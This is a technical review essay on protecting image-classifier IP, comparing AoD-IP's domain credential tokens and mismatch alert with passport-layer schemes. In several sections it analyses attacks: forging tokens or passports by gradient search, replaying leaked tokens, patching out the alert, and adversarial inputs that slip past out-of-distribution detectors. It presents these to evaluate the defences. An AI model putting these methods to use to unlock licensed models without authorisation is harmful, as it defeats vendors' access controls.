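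More seriously, these accuracy tests don't isolate the effect of the credential. In every task, the unauthorized domain at test time is the one the model was trained to reject. In the task with art authorized and clip art unauthorized, a model that ignored credentials and rejected all clip art would do well on art, product pictures and real-world photographs and badly on clip art, as AoD-IP did. The experiments could have ruled this out by submitting product pictures with the art key, or by issuing a clip-art key to the same model and checking whether it then classified clip art accurately.

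Some indirect evidence suggests that the credential matters. The loss trains the model to reject pictures in altered styles, yet the model accepts real pictures in new styles when they come with their own keys, which would be hard to explain if it ignored the keys altogether. Still, a table of results for matched and mismatched pairs within one model would have been much better evidence, because cases D to F are central to the design.

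### Comparison with six earlier methods

Wang and colleagues compared AoD-IP with the original non-transferable learning method, CUTI-domain, CUPI-domain, H-NTL, SOPHON and IP-CLIP. For each method they measured how many percentage points of accuracy the protection removed. A vendor wants a large drop on unauthorized data and a small one on authorized data.

| Method | Office-Home-65: unauthorized drop | Office-Home-65: authorized drop | Mini-DomainNet: unauthorized drop | Mini-DomainNet: authorized drop |
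|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 39.79 | 0.57 | 50.48 | 1.00 |
| CUTI-domain | 61.24 | 1.38 | 63.29 | 2.20 |
| CUPI-domain | 63.08 | 0.75 | 64.90 | 1.40 |
| H-NTL | 69.34 | 19.38 | 74.38 | 16.70 |
| SOPHON | 46.80 | 6.55 | 48.48 | 8.84 |
| IP-CLIP | 64.98 | 0.20 | 65.48 | 0.33 |
| AoD-IP | 74.57 | 0.13 | 69.80 | 0.26 |

H-NTL blocked more unauthorized use on Mini-DomainNet, but only by damaging the model for authorized users too. To combine the two accuracy drops into one score, Wang and colleagues subtract the authorized drop from the unauthorized drop and multiply the result by accuracy on authorized data. On Office-Home-65, AoD-IP averages 63.47 and IP-CLIP, which comes second, averages 55.10. The gap is smaller on Mini-DomainNet, at 58.49 against 54.68.

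The group adapted all six competing methods to CLIP, and had written three of them itself. The other three (the original method, H-NTL and SOPHON) came from elsewhere, and their inventors might have tuned them better for this purpose. H-NTL's adaptation seems to have failed on Mini-DomainNet, where its accuracy on sketches was 42.0% even with sketches authorized, compared with 80.7% for the unprotected model.

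### Adding a watermark to the images

A second set of tests is harder because the model has to reject domains that the vendor couldn't sample in advance and users who lack a secret watermark. Wang and colleagues embed this watermark in the authorized images, much like the authorized patch in non-transferable learning. Images without it count as unauthorized, even if they come from the right domain.

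On Office-Home-65, AoD-IP classified 81.8% of watermarked art correctly but only 1.6% of art without the watermark. Over all four domains, its accuracy averaged 77.5% on authorized images and 3.8% on unauthorized ones, compared with 76.0% and 7.0% for IP-CLIP. The highest accuracies on unauthorized images were in Office-31, where models authorized for watermarked webcam pictures still classified 26.6% of unmarked Amazon pictures correctly.

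This extra protection lowers authorized accuracy, a loss that the headline figures don't include. On Office-Home-65, AoD-IP's authorized accuracy averaged 85.7% without the watermark, about 8 points higher than with it. The largest drop was on clip art, from 74.9% to 56.5%. The earlier methods also did badly on watermarked clip art, with accuracies between 43.0% and 58.2%, so the setting itself probably caused the drop.

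The watermark tests don't isolate the effect of the credential token either. The accepted images all carry the watermark and the rejected ones appear to lack it, so a model that detected only the watermark could produce the same results.

### A leaked, replayed or forged token

Wang and colleagues tested AoD-IP on unauthorized domains and on images without the watermark, and measured how often it recognised unauthorized input. None of these tests involved an attacker who steals, replays or forges a token, so the effects of such attacks on AoD-IP can only be inferred from its design.

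Suppose the technician copies the hospital's model files and token and gives both to the clinic across town. If the clinic has the same brand of scanner, its scans match the token, so the model should work at full accuracy without raising an alert. If the clinic has another brand, the model should reject most of its scans. A domain key therefore limits the damage from a leak, but the people most likely to want a stolen key are those with the same kind of data.

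If a token depends only on the domain, two hospitals with the same scanner may hold the same token, so the vendor couldn't tell which of them leaked it. Cancelling the token would be even harder, because the model files contain no list of valid tokens to delete it from. The vendor would probably have to retrain the projectors, replace the files at every hospital and issue new keys, and the clinic could still use its old copy.

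Replay needs even less, because an eavesdropper who records a request's image and token in readable form can attach the token to a new scan from the same brand of scanner. If tokens are fixed for each domain, the model can't distinguish this request from the hospital's own. If they vary by image, the attack works only when the model accepts a token made for another image from the same domain, which it probably would if the token represents the whole domain.

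An encrypted connection or a challenge-response check in front of the model would help against the eavesdropper, but not against a technician who runs the copied files without either protection.

Forging is the most interesting case, because the attacker doesn't need a genuine token at all. Someone with white-box access has both encoders and the image and domain projectors. The only missing input is a single vector. The attacker can search for it much as the clinic searched for a working mask, starting with random numbers and using labelled scans to improve them step by step:

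new token = old token − step size × gradient of the average error

The gradient lists, for each number in the token, how fast the error would change if that number grew. The model's weights don't change. The attack is close to prompt learning, an ordinary way of adapting CLIP to a new task by training a few vectors in the prompt and leaving the rest of the model alone. Keeping the encryption projector secret doesn't prevent the attack, since the attacker can search for a token that works without knowing how the vendor makes them.

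The attacker might not even need labels. The model outputs an alert when it classifies an input as unauthorized, so the attacker could search for a token that makes the alert unlikely. Such a token might still produce wrong predictions, but the attacker could check for this with a few labelled scans.

AoD-IP's main convenience may make forging easier. The vendor can open a new domain by sending a vector, without changing the files the customer already has. So for each domain the vendor could add this way, some vector opens it in those files. The hospital could search for the vector for its second scanner instead of paying for it. It has plenty of scans from that machine, and its radiologists can label them.

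The training described in the paper gives little reason to expect the search to fail. It teaches the model to reject wrong data that comes with a genuine token, but no term in the loss covers random or optimized tokens. Similar attacks have succeeded against passport layers, an older kind of gate inside a model. The search could still fail if working tokens are so rare that small adjustments never lead to one, or if a forged token works on the few labelled scans but fails on others. The results tables don't show how the model behaves with a random token or with none.

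Testing this would need only modest hardware, as Wang and colleagues ran all their experiments on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. A researcher could freeze the released model, optimize tokens from several random starting points with different numbers of labelled images, and measure accuracy on images the search hadn't used. The right comparison would be ordinary prompt learning on public CLIP with the same labelled images, because if that did equally well, the attacker would have gained nothing by forging a key.

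## When the key and the input do not match: how the alert works and how often it errs

AoD-IP raises its alert through an extra category, "unauthorized". A model that sorts pictures into N kinds of object computes N + 1 probabilities, the last one for that category. If that last probability is the highest, the program flags the request. Otherwise it returns the most probable kind of object.

Suppose a user submits a photograph of a chair with the key for paintings. If the model gives 55% to "unauthorized", 40% to "chair" and 5% to everything else, the user gets an alert. If it gives 45% to "unauthorized" and 50% to "chair", the user gets the answer "chair" and no alert. The prediction and the alert come from the same list of probabilities, although Wang and colleagues describe them as separate paths in a dual-path output. There is no separate check to catch the photograph when "chair" has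 the highest probability.

When the key is missing rather than mismatched, the prompt lacks its credential token and, according to Wang and colleagues, inference halts. The user gets an error and no probabilities. This would help a nurse whose software failed to load the key, but someone with the model's files could fill the empty slot with any list of numbers of the right length. The model would then run, and only the "unauthorized" category could keep that person from getting an answer.

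### What the three alert measures mean

Wang and colleagues report three measures of the alert's accuracy. R_a is the share of images from the original authorized domain that the model accepts, so the false-alert rate is 100% minus R_a. R_u is the share of images from the unauthorized domain that the model flags, so the missed-alert rate is 100% minus R_u. They define R_e only loosely, but it seems to be the share of images from the newly added domains that the model accepts when they are paired with those domains' keys.

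In the main tests, the three measures range from 81.9% to 100%. The table gives their averages, in percent, calculated from the results for every task in each collection.

| Collection | R_a | R_e | R_u | Lowest R_u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 99.4 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| Office-Home-65 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 90.6 | 83.9 |
| Mini-DomainNet | 92.2 | 92.7 | 85.5 | 81.9 |

The alert works almost perfectly on Office-31, the smallest collection, and worst on Mini-DomainNet, the largest. The model missed about one unauthorized image in seven there, and R_u was below 90% in all twelve of its tasks.

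The alert did better when the authorized images also carried a secret watermark. R_a averaged 98.8%, and R_u averaged 92.9% (range 89.4% to 96.4%). Wang and colleagues report an average above 97% for this setting, but that figure combines all three measures and understates how often alerts were missed.

### Most alerts can be false

Even a false-alert rate of a few percent can produce many false alerts, because authorized requests may greatly outnumber mismatched ones. In one Mini-DomainNet task, with paintings authorized and real photographs unauthorized, R_a was 93.3% and R_u was 81.9%. Suppose the hospital's classifier had the same rates, and 1% of its 10,000 monthly requests were scans from the wrong machine.

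The model would flag about 82 of the 100 mismatched scans. It would also flag 6.7% of the 9,900 licensed scans, which is about 663. Of the 745 alerts, only 11% would be real. In general, if m is the share of requests that are mismatched,

share of alerts that are real = m × R_u / [m × R_u + (1 − m) × (1 − R_a)].

If 10% of requests were mismatched, 58% of alerts would be real. If half were mismatched, as in many laboratory tests, 92% would be real. With the average rates from the watermark tests instead, 44% of alerts would be real at the hospital's 1% mismatch rate. That is much better, but most alerts would still be false.

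The hospital also loses a diagnosis with each false alert, because the model returns "unauthorized" instead. Staff who saw eight false alerts for every real one would probably start ignoring them. A vendor who concluded from a single alert that the hospital had broken its licence would usually be wrong.

Counting alerts over a whole month would give better evidence. If all 10,000 scans were licensed, the model would raise about 670 alerts, typically varying by about 25 by chance. The 100 mismatched scans would add about 75. But to notice the increase, the vendor would need to know the hospital's normal false-alert rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. In the three tasks where paintings were the authorized domain, the rate varied from 6.7% to 10.1% depending on which domain the model had learned to reject.

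AoD-IP's rule has no setting for trading false alerts against missed mismatches. A vendor could add one by flagging a request whenever the probability of "unauthorized" exceeded a chosen threshold, whether or not it was the highest probability. Raising the threshold would reduce false alerts but let more mismatched scans through. Wang and colleagues report results only for the original rule, so it is unclear how many more mismatched scans the vendor would miss.

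### What happens to inputs that escape the alert

Comparing R_u with the accuracy figures shows that the model correctly classifies most of the unauthorized images it fails to flag. Flagged images count as misclassified, so any unauthorized image that the model classifies correctly was not flagged.

When paintings were authorized and photographs were not, 18.1% of the photographs escaped the alert. The model correctly classified 23.1% of the photographs in the test of the painting key, 15.7% in the test of the clip-art key and 13.8% in the test of the sketch key, an average of 17.5%. If the 18.1% escape rate (R_u) is an average over the same three keys, the model correctly classified about 97% of the photographs that escaped.

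Wang and colleagues don't say how they averaged R_u, but the figure can't describe the first key alone. When real photographs were authorized and art was not, the model correctly classified 24.3% of the art in the test of the first key, yet R_u implies that only 11.3% escaped the alert. The same contradiction appears in seven of the 24 tasks on Office-Home-65 and Mini-DomainNet. Averaging over the keys removes it in all seven.

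Over those 24 tasks, the model correctly classified about 90% of the images that escaped the alert, with a range from 67% to 97%. The unprotected model scored about 83% on the same domains. The images that escape may be unusually easy, but either way the model hasn't learned to misclassify them.

The training loss explains this. Unlike the loss in non-transferable learning, AoD-IP's loss only raises the probability of "unauthorized" on blocked images, and no term trains the model to mistake a chair for a table. The low accuracy on unauthorized data is therefore mostly another measurement of the alert, and little else protects the model when the alert fails.

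Someone with the files might not need to evade the alert. They could edit the program to ignore the probability for "unauthorized" and report the highest of the others, which would be far less work than forging a key. In the example with 55% for "unauthorized" and 40% for "chair", the edited program would answer "chair". The edit would work in general only if training left the objects in the right order below "unauthorized". The high accuracy on escaped images makes that plausible, but those are the images on which the training had the least effect. Measuring accuracy with the "unauthorized" category removed would settle the question, and would require changing perhaps one line of the test program.

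### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The alert is a special case of out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs that differ from a model's training data. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes the usual method. A detector computes a score S(x) for each input x and accepts the input if the score is at least a threshold τ. Otherwise, the system gives a warning or sends the input to a person for review.

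Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score. The simplest use the highest probability the model assigns to any category, on the assumption that it is lower for unfamiliar inputs. Others combine the raw scores of all categories into one number, called the energy. Distance-based detectors measure how far the input's representation lies from those of the training data. Others alter the input slightly and measure how much the model's output changes.

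Most of these methods can work with a model that is already trained and need no examples of what to reject. AoD-IP's alert needs such examples because its training includes an "unauthorized" category. The alert also depends on the key, so the same photograph should pass with one key and set off an alert with another.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. A model can be more confident about a sharp scan from the wrong machine than about a blurred one from the licensed machine. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) notes that modern models often give confident wrong answers to out-of-distribution inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach, arguing that some detectors confuse being uncertain with being out of distribution, while others confuse an unusual representation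 with an unusual source.

AoD-IP avoids part of this problem by training on the difference between domains instead of relying on low confidence. But Li and colleagues also find that training on out-of-distribution examples doesn't fix the mismatch between what detectors measure and what they are meant to detect. Their criticism concerns ordinary detectors, which have no credential indicating the expected domain, so it may apply less strongly to AoD-IP.

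Classification accuracy is also an unreliable guide to detection performance. *One Model, Many Behaviors* finds this in a comparison of 21 detection methods on 56 differently trained versions of the same network. AoD-IP's results fit this pattern. Its accuracy on authorized images was nearly the same on Office-Home-65 and Mini-DomainNet, but its average missed-alert rate was 9.4% on the first and 14.5% on the second.

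### Inputs designed to evade a detector

All of AoD-IP's alert measurements used ordinary images. An attacker can make small, deliberate changes to an input until the detector accepts it. Stoica and colleagues distinguish attacks that make a familiar input look unfamiliar, which cause false alerts, from attacks that make an unfamiliar input look familiar. The hospital would need the second kind to use its unlicensed scanner.

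Detectors that do well against attackers who don't account for them can fail completely against attackers who do. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests detectors on heavily altered images that still make a classifier give the answer the attacker wants. Detectors based on the highest probability or the energy caught none of these images, while a distance-based detector caught all of them at a 5% false-alert rate. When the attacker added a tiny penalty for distance to the calculation that produced the images, the distance-based detector's detection rate fell to 0%, and the images still fooled the classifier at least 99% of the time.

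Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, found something similar with a detector that combines three signals: the energy, how close the model is to changing its answer, and whether the answer is stable when the image is flipped or cropped. Against attacks that targeted only the classifier, it had the best average performance of the 16 detectors they compared. They then gave an attacker full access to the detector and let each pixel value change by at most 4/255, or 1.6% of its range. At a 5% false-alert rate, 86% to 99% of the attacked images were misclassified and went undetected on the four networks they tested. On one network, the figure was only 16% for an attack that ignored the detector.

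Gursoy and Mansard's percentages don't apply to the hospital. Gursoy and Mansard started from familiar images and made the model misread them, while the hospital would start from unfamiliar scans and want correct readings. Their method still applies, because an attacker with the weights can adjust the scan's pixels step by step, much as in the search for a forged token, until "unauthorized" no longer has the highest probability.

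AoD-IP may be an easy target because it runs on CLIP, which *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes as highly vulnerable to small input changes when the attacker has its weights. The attacker would still have to keep the correct category ranked first and compute a new change for every scan, whereas a forged token would work for all of them.

An attacker without the model's weights can estimate which adjustments help by changing an image slightly and measuring how the output changes. Xiang and colleagues used this technique to improve their disguises for blocked images. The models they attacked gave no alerts, so they could measure only the ordinary outputs. On the small-photograph test where the disguises alone did worst, the technique raised accuracy on blocked images from 32.3% to 39.8%. Against AoD-IP, an attacker could measure the probability of "unauthorized" directly,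 which would probably work better.

Stoica and colleagues propose a defence called ROSS, which makes several copies of each input, adds random noise to each copy, and takes the median of their scores. It then gives extra credit to inputs whose scores are high and hardly vary between copies, because scores for unfamiliar inputs tend to vary more. They measure performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. Under attack, ROSS's AUROC was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods.

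That is a large gain, but each request needs several runs of the model, and the amount of noise that protects best against attacks isn't the amount that works best on ordinary inputs. A vendor would also have to put ROSS where the attacker couldn't remove it, which is difficult on the hospital's own computer.

### Alerts, silent wrong answers and refusals

An alert is much safer for honest users than a model that silently gives worse answers. In AoD-IP's 24 tasks on the two larger collections, only about 1% of unauthorized images got a wrong answer without an alert. Most of the images that triggered no alert were classified correctly, which harms the vendor but not the patient.

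A refusal withholds the answer entirely. To the user, an AoD-IP alert is much like a refusal if the software shows only the top category. If it shows the full list of probabilities, a hurried user might read the second entry as the diagnosis.

Attackers testing guessed credentials learn different amounts from the three responses. Silent degradation gives them no explicit sign of failure, but they can check whether a credential works with a few labelled inputs. With 65 equally common categories, a useless credential gives the right answer for one picture by chance about 1.5% of the time, and for two in a row about 0.02% of the time. If the model only sorts scans into healthy and diseased, the attacker needs more labelled inputs, because ten correct answers in a row would still occur by chance about once in a thousand tries.

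With an alert, the attacker no longer needs those labels. The alert helps the attacker more if the model returns probabilities, because a fall in "unauthorized" from 90% to 80% shows that a change to the token or the image brought the attacker closer. If the model only accepts or refuses, the attacker learns only whether the attempt worked. A vendor that hosts the model can send the same refusal for a missing key, a wrong key and mismatched data, and can block a customer after repeated failures. Neither measure works against someone who has the model files and can read the probabilities before the program hides them.

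AoD-IP shows its alert to whoever is running the model and has no part that reports to the vendor. Wang and colleagues present the alert as a way for users to tell legitimate predictions from unauthorized ones, and it would do that for the hospital nurse with the wrong scan. On their conference poster, they also ask vendors whether a stolen model is "running on your competitor's servers right now". If a competitor ran a stolen copy on mismatched data, the alert would appear on the competitor's screen.

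The vendor could have the software send alerts over the internet or keep a log for inspection. A hospital that agreed to this in its licence might leave the reporting on, which would make the monthly count of alerts somewhat useful. But a thief would run a stolen copy on a machine without a network connection, or delete the reporting code, so the vendor would receive no alerts.

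## Passport layers and forged passports

Unlike AoD-IP, an older gate called the passport layer has faced real forging attacks. Its credential, the passport, is also a set of numbers that the model uses in its calculations.

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, designed passports to settle disputes over who owns a model. They had found that watermarks were easy to fake. For a model with a 256-bit watermark in its weights, they computed a counterfeit in 50 seconds without any training data, and the standard test then detected both watermarks. The counterfeit was possible because the model's accuracy did not depend on the watermark. A model with a passport should be accurate with the genuine passport and fail with any other, so the passport also restricts who can use the model.

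### How a passport changes the prediction

Each layer of an image network computes many channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that records where some pattern, such as an edge, appears in the picture. The network computes it by convolution, which means sliding a small grid of weights W over the layer's input. A normalization layer then subtracts the channel's mean, divides by its spread, multiplies by a scale γ and adds a shift β:

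output = γ × normalized value + β

Training normally finds γ and β for each channel and stores them with the other weights. A passport layer doesn't store them. The program computes them from two secret arrays, P_γ and P_β, which make up the passport for that layer:

γ = average(W ∗ P_γ)

β = average(W ∗ P_β)

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution. The program convolves the passport with the same weights it applies to the picture's features, then averages the result.

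Suppose a channel combines two input grids, with a weight of 0.5 for one and −0.3 for the other. If the genuine P_γ averages 0.8 on the first grid and −0.2 on the second, then

γ = 0.5 × 0.8 + (−0.3) × (−0.2) = 0.46.

Let β be −0.08. Where the pattern is strongly present, with a normalized value of 1.5, the output is 0.46 × 1.5 − 0.08 = 0.61. Where it is absent, with a value of −1.5, the output is −0.77, and the network's next step replaces negative numbers with 0.

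Suppose someone supplies a wrong P_γ with averages of −0.5 and 0.4. The scale becomes −0.37. With the same shift, the value 1.5 gives −0.635, which becomes 0, and the value −1.5 gives 0.475. The channel's output is now positive where the pattern is absent and 0 where it is present. When this happens in hundreds of channels, the later layers receive little usable information.

Fan and colleagues also used the signs of the scale factors to store a signature, such as the owner's name in binary code, with one bit per channel. During training they added the term

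sign loss = sum over channels of max(0.1 − b × γ, 0),

where b is +1 or −1 depending on the bit. The term is 0 when every scale factor has the required sign and is at least 0.1 in size.

The passport for each passport layer was the set of features a trained network produced from one picture, picked at random from 20. Three passport layers allow 20³ = 8,000 combinations. Someone who knew the pictures and the network could try them all, so the pictures have to stay secret too.

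### Who needs the passport

Fan and colleagues describe three schemes, V1, V2 and V3. In V1, the owner delivers the passport with the model, and the user's software supplies it for every prediction. This makes predictions about 10% slower and leaves the user responsible for guarding the passport.

In V2, training alternates between the passport and an ordinary set of scale factors and shifts. Users receive the model with the ordinary set, while the owner keeps the passport for a possible court case. V3 adds a watermark based on preset answers, so the owner can check a suspicious model over the internet before asking for its weights.

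Only V1 restricts who can use the model, because a stolen V2 or V3 model runs without a passport. Even V1 needs the passport only once, because the passport is the same for every picture and so γ and β are too. A technician at the hospital could run the classifier, save the computed γ and β, put them in ordinary normalization layers and delete the passport. In AlexNet, the smaller of the two networks that Fan and colleagues tested, three layers with 896 channels in total use passports. The technician would have to save 1,792 numbers, a γ and a β for each channel, in a model with about 2.5 million weights.

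### The original forging tests

The tests used two sets of small photographs, CIFAR10 with ten categories and CIFAR100 with a hundred. Random passports reduced the accuracy of both AlexNet and the larger ResNet-18 to chance, about 10% on CIFAR10 and 1% on CIFAR100.

In the next test, the attacker had the weights and the original training data. They left the weights unchanged and searched for scale factors and shifts that made the model accurate. On CIFAR10, the attack reached at most 84% accuracy for AlexNet and 70% for ResNet-18, compared with 90.9% and 94.6% with genuine passports. On CIFAR100, it reached between 35% and 44%.

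The third attacker was an insider who also had the genuine passport and the signature, and who tried to make a working passport as different from the genuine one as possible. If the insider kept all the signs, accuracy didn't drop. Changing 10% of the signs lowered accuracy on CIFAR100 by about 5 percentage points, and changing half lowered it by about 50.

Fan and colleagues count all of this as a successful defence. That is reasonable for an ownership dispute, since a forged passport with the original signs still encodes the owner's signature, and a court could reject a claimant whose passport gives only 84%. But a gate has to prevent unauthorised use of the model, and 84% may be good enough for a thief. The insider's result is worse, because a different passport can work as well as the genuine one.

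In the one-channel example, a P_γ with averages of 0.5 and −0.7 also gives a scale of 0.46. Infinitely many other passports do too, because there is one equation and two unknowns. In AlexNet's last convolution layer, P_γ contains 16,384 numbers (256 grids of 8 by 8) but determines only 256 scale factors, so someone can change it in at least 16,128 independent directions without affecting any of them. The passports Fan and colleagues issued all came from pictures, but the program doesn't check where a passport came from.

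### Passport-aware normalization

V2 works poorly with batch normalization, the most common normalization method, which uses means and spreads recorded during training. A channel's values differ depending on whether the passport is in use, so one set of records suits neither case. *Passport-aware Normalization for Deep Model Protection* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that on CIFAR100, an unprotected ResNet-18 with batch normalization was 76.6% accurate, while one trained with Fan's passports was 1.9% accurate once the passport had been removed for delivery. Switching to another kind of normalization avoids this drop but lowers accuracy by several points.

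Zhang and colleagues instead give the model two branches with separate records:

without passport: output = γ₀ × (x − μ₀)/σ₀ + β₀

with passport: output = γ₁ × (x − μ₁)/σ₁ + β₁

Here x is a value in the channel, and μ and σ are the recorded mean and spread. They also put two small trainable layers between the passport and its scale factors, so that

γ₁ = w₂ · g(w₁ · average(W ∗ P_γ)),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of those layers and g is a simple nonlinear function. The delivered ResNet-18 was 74.4% accurate on CIFAR100, or 76.2% when only the last three normalization layers had passport branches.

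The owner removes the passport branch before delivery, so this model also predicts without a passport, but the forging tests are still informative about passports. When an attacker started with random passports and improved them step by step, AlexNet reached 44.0% accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 62.9% for Fan's design. When an insider flipped 10% of the signs, a ResNet-18 reached 6.2% on CIFAR100, compared with 55.7% for Fan's design.

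The extra layers seemed to have made forging much harder, though a test like this only shows how well one search did. Fan and colleagues' own search had reached 84% on AlexNet, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because they had adjusted the scale factors directly and protected fewer layers.

### The 2023 attack

*Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes a much better search. The attacker has the model's weights and a little labelled data but no passport. The clinic across town would be in this position if it got a copy of the hospital's V1 model without the passport. The attacker can easily find the passport layers because their scale factors and shifts are missing.

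The attack relies on many different sets of scale factors giving good accuracy. To check this, Chen and colleagues took a ResNet-18 with one passport layer of 64 channels, started the scale factors from various random combinations of +1 and −1, and trained on all of CIFAR10. Accuracy always returned to about 94.7%, the same as with the genuine passport, although only about 60% of the scale factors' signs matched the genuine ones. They write that they fine-tuned "the model", which may mean that the other weights changed too. If so, the result is weaker evidence for the attack, which changes only the scale factors and shifts.

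Finding such a set is harder when data is scarce. Fan and colleagues had noticed that scale factors rarely change sign during training. As a factor approaches zero, its channel's output shrinks, and so does the training signal that would push the factor past zero. A search that starts with the wrong signs can therefore get stuck.

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the passport computation with a small trainable network that outputs all the scale factors of a layer together. Every factor then depends on many shared weights, so a modest change to those weights can change the sign of several factors at once. On a ResNet-18 with 18 passport layers, the shared network reached 92.1%, compared with 83.9% for a version with a separate network for each factor. Neither version takes the image as input, so its output is fixed once training ends. The attacker can then keep the scale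 factors and discard the network.

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Direct search" means adjusting the scale factors and shifts without the extra network. Caltech-101 and Caltech-256 are photograph collections with about 100 and 250 categories.

| Model and data | Attacker's share of training data | Genuine passport | Direct search | Shared network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 10% (5,000 images) | 90.2 | 83.6 | 88.2 |
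| AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 2% (1,000 images) | 90.2 | 64.8 | 84.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR100 | 10% (5,000 images) | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR100 | 2% (1,000 images) | 75.1 | 53.9 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-101 | 10% | 70.9 | 57.2 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 10% | 55.4 | 24.9 | 47.9 |

The last four rows used ten passport layers. In further tests on CIFAR10 with 10% of the data, Chen and colleagues varied the number of passport layers, up to 5 in AlexNet and 18 in ResNet-18. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.1 points on AlexNet or 2.7 points on ResNet-18, so adding passport layers didn't help the owner much.

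The forged scale factors were clearly not copies of the genuine ones. Between 25% and 80% of their signs differed on AlexNet, and between 25% and 50% on ResNet-18. Two unrelated signatures would differ in about half their bits.

An attacker doesn't need the owner's images either. In one test, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 40,000 CIFAR10 images and attacked it with 10,000 others. The attack reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for the genuine passport, even though 92% of the signs were different. Fan and colleagues had ruined their models by flipping more than half the signs at random, but those flips left everything else unchanged, while the attack readjusts all the scale factors and shifts together.

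Chen and colleagues don't report how well the attacker would do by training a new model on the same data, which would show how much the stolen weights helped. Copies of a ten-category classifier that Pei and colleagues trained on 1,000 query results reached only 43% accuracy. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the 84% in the table's second row came from the stolen model.

### Replies to the attack

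Chen and colleagues suggest two remedies. The owner could use a secret key to choose where the passport layers go, or tie the passport to the values passing through the network instead of to its weights.

Other designs use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. In Trapdoor Normalization, which Xu, Cui and Chang (2025) review in *CHIP*, the signature encoded in the signs is a hash of the passport. A forger who finds a different passport can't make its hash match the signature. That settles the ownership dispute, but the check takes place in court. The model never computes the hash, so the forged passport still gives good predictions.

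*Steganographic Passport* (Cui, Meng and colleagues, 2024) uses a hash in the same way. It also has the owner give each customer a picture that looks like the owner's passport but contains a hidden image identifying the customer, so new customers don't require new training. In addition, it makes the passport affect the step after normalization, where the network replaces negative numbers with 0. This change is close to the second remedy Chen and colleagues proposed.

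They tested the design against the 2023 attack, with an attacker who had stolen both branches of the model and 10% of the training data. The table shows percent accuracy for models with batch normalization.

| Data | ResNet-18, genuine | ResNet-18, forged | AlexNet, genuine | AlexNet, forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 16.1 |
| CIFAR100 | 76.1 | 50.3 | 67.9 | 1.0 |
| Caltech-101 | 73.6 | 50.1 | 72.0 | 35.9 |
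| Caltech-256 | 53.7 | 38.4 | 46.1 | 4.9 |

The defence works well on AlexNet but poorly on ResNet-18, where using a forged passport on CIFAR10 lowers accuracy by only two points, to 92.9%. Replacing the step after normalization with a smoother function, the sigmoid, reduced the forged passport's accuracy to 17.8%, but leaky ReLU, another common choice, left it at 91.9%. The older passport-aware normalization gave no protection on ResNet-18, where forged and genuine passports both averaged 74.1% accuracy over the four datasets.

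Two features of the test favour the defender. Cui and colleagues used the version of the attack with a separate network for each scale factor, which Chen and colleagues had found to be the weaker version. They also required the forged passport to match a signature derived from its hash, because their attacker wants to claim ownership. An attacker who only wants predictions wouldn't need to match the signature.

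That person wouldn't need a passport anyway, because customers receive the branch that runs without one. The customer's picture shows that they have a licence but doesn't unlock anything. Cui and colleagues also tried and failed to forge these pictures and the key that reveals the hidden image. They tested whether fine-tuning or deleting weights would erase the signature.

CHIP restores the passport requirement by giving each customer a slightly different copy of the model that should work only with that customer's passport. Xu and colleagues had noticed that earlier passport layers tolerate errors because averaging and the small trainable layers smooth out differences between passports. They therefore added a direct connection that feeds a shrunken copy of the passport into the scale factors. This connection kept accuracy below 21% for every mismatched pair among five customers, whereas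 one customer's passport had given 92.5% accuracy on another customer's copy without it. Making five such copies took six to eleven minutes.

Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of forgery. In the first, they tried 100 random passports on an AlexNet, and its accuracy on CIFAR10 averaged 10.2%. In the second, an attacker with the genuine passport and 30% of the training data made a passport as different from the genuine one as possible. Such passports worked almost as well as genuine ones on four earlier designs, including those of Fan and colleagues and Cui and colleagues. On CHIP, they lowered accuracy by 13.7 points on average, but AlexNet was still 82.4% accurate on CIFAR10.

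Neither test covers the 2023 attack, in which the attacker has no passport and searches for the scale factors directly. The new connection may not help much against this attack, because it only changes how the program computes the scale factors from the passport, and the attack skips that step. CHIP also doesn't prevent a customer from saving the computed scale factors and sharing a copy of the model that needs no passport. The leak could then be hard to trace, because the training makes every customer's scale factors nearly the same.

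More recent work uses passports for other purposes. *TrustErase* (2026) describes SEAL, which hides a passport in a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that customizes a large model. The owner multiplies the passport into the adapter's weights before release, so the adapter runs without a separate credential. *TrustErase* itself uses the link between passport and performance to make a model forget selected data.

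### Why a secret credential can have substitutes

The genuine passport stayed secret throughout the 2023 attack, but secrecy didn't help because a passport layer calculates with the passport without checking it against anything. Any numbers that lead to good predictions will work. Hiding the genuine passport therefore protects only one possible credential, while a passport layer is secure only if every credential that gives the model a low average error is hard to find.

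A continuous credential is made of numbers that can vary by small amounts. A slightly wrong one usually works only slightly worse than the right one, so an attacker with the weights can follow the gradient of the error towards a working credential. This method fails on a password, because a guess with one wrong character gets the same refusal as a guess with twenty.

Tests with random credentials are weak evidence about how hard a credential is to forge. Suppose a gate needs 256 numbers, and a random value has a one in ten chance of being acceptable for each. A random credential then works with a probability of 1 in 10²⁵⁶, so even a billion failures would be unsurprising. A step-by-step search adjusts all 256 numbers at once and doesn't depend on guessing them all by chance.

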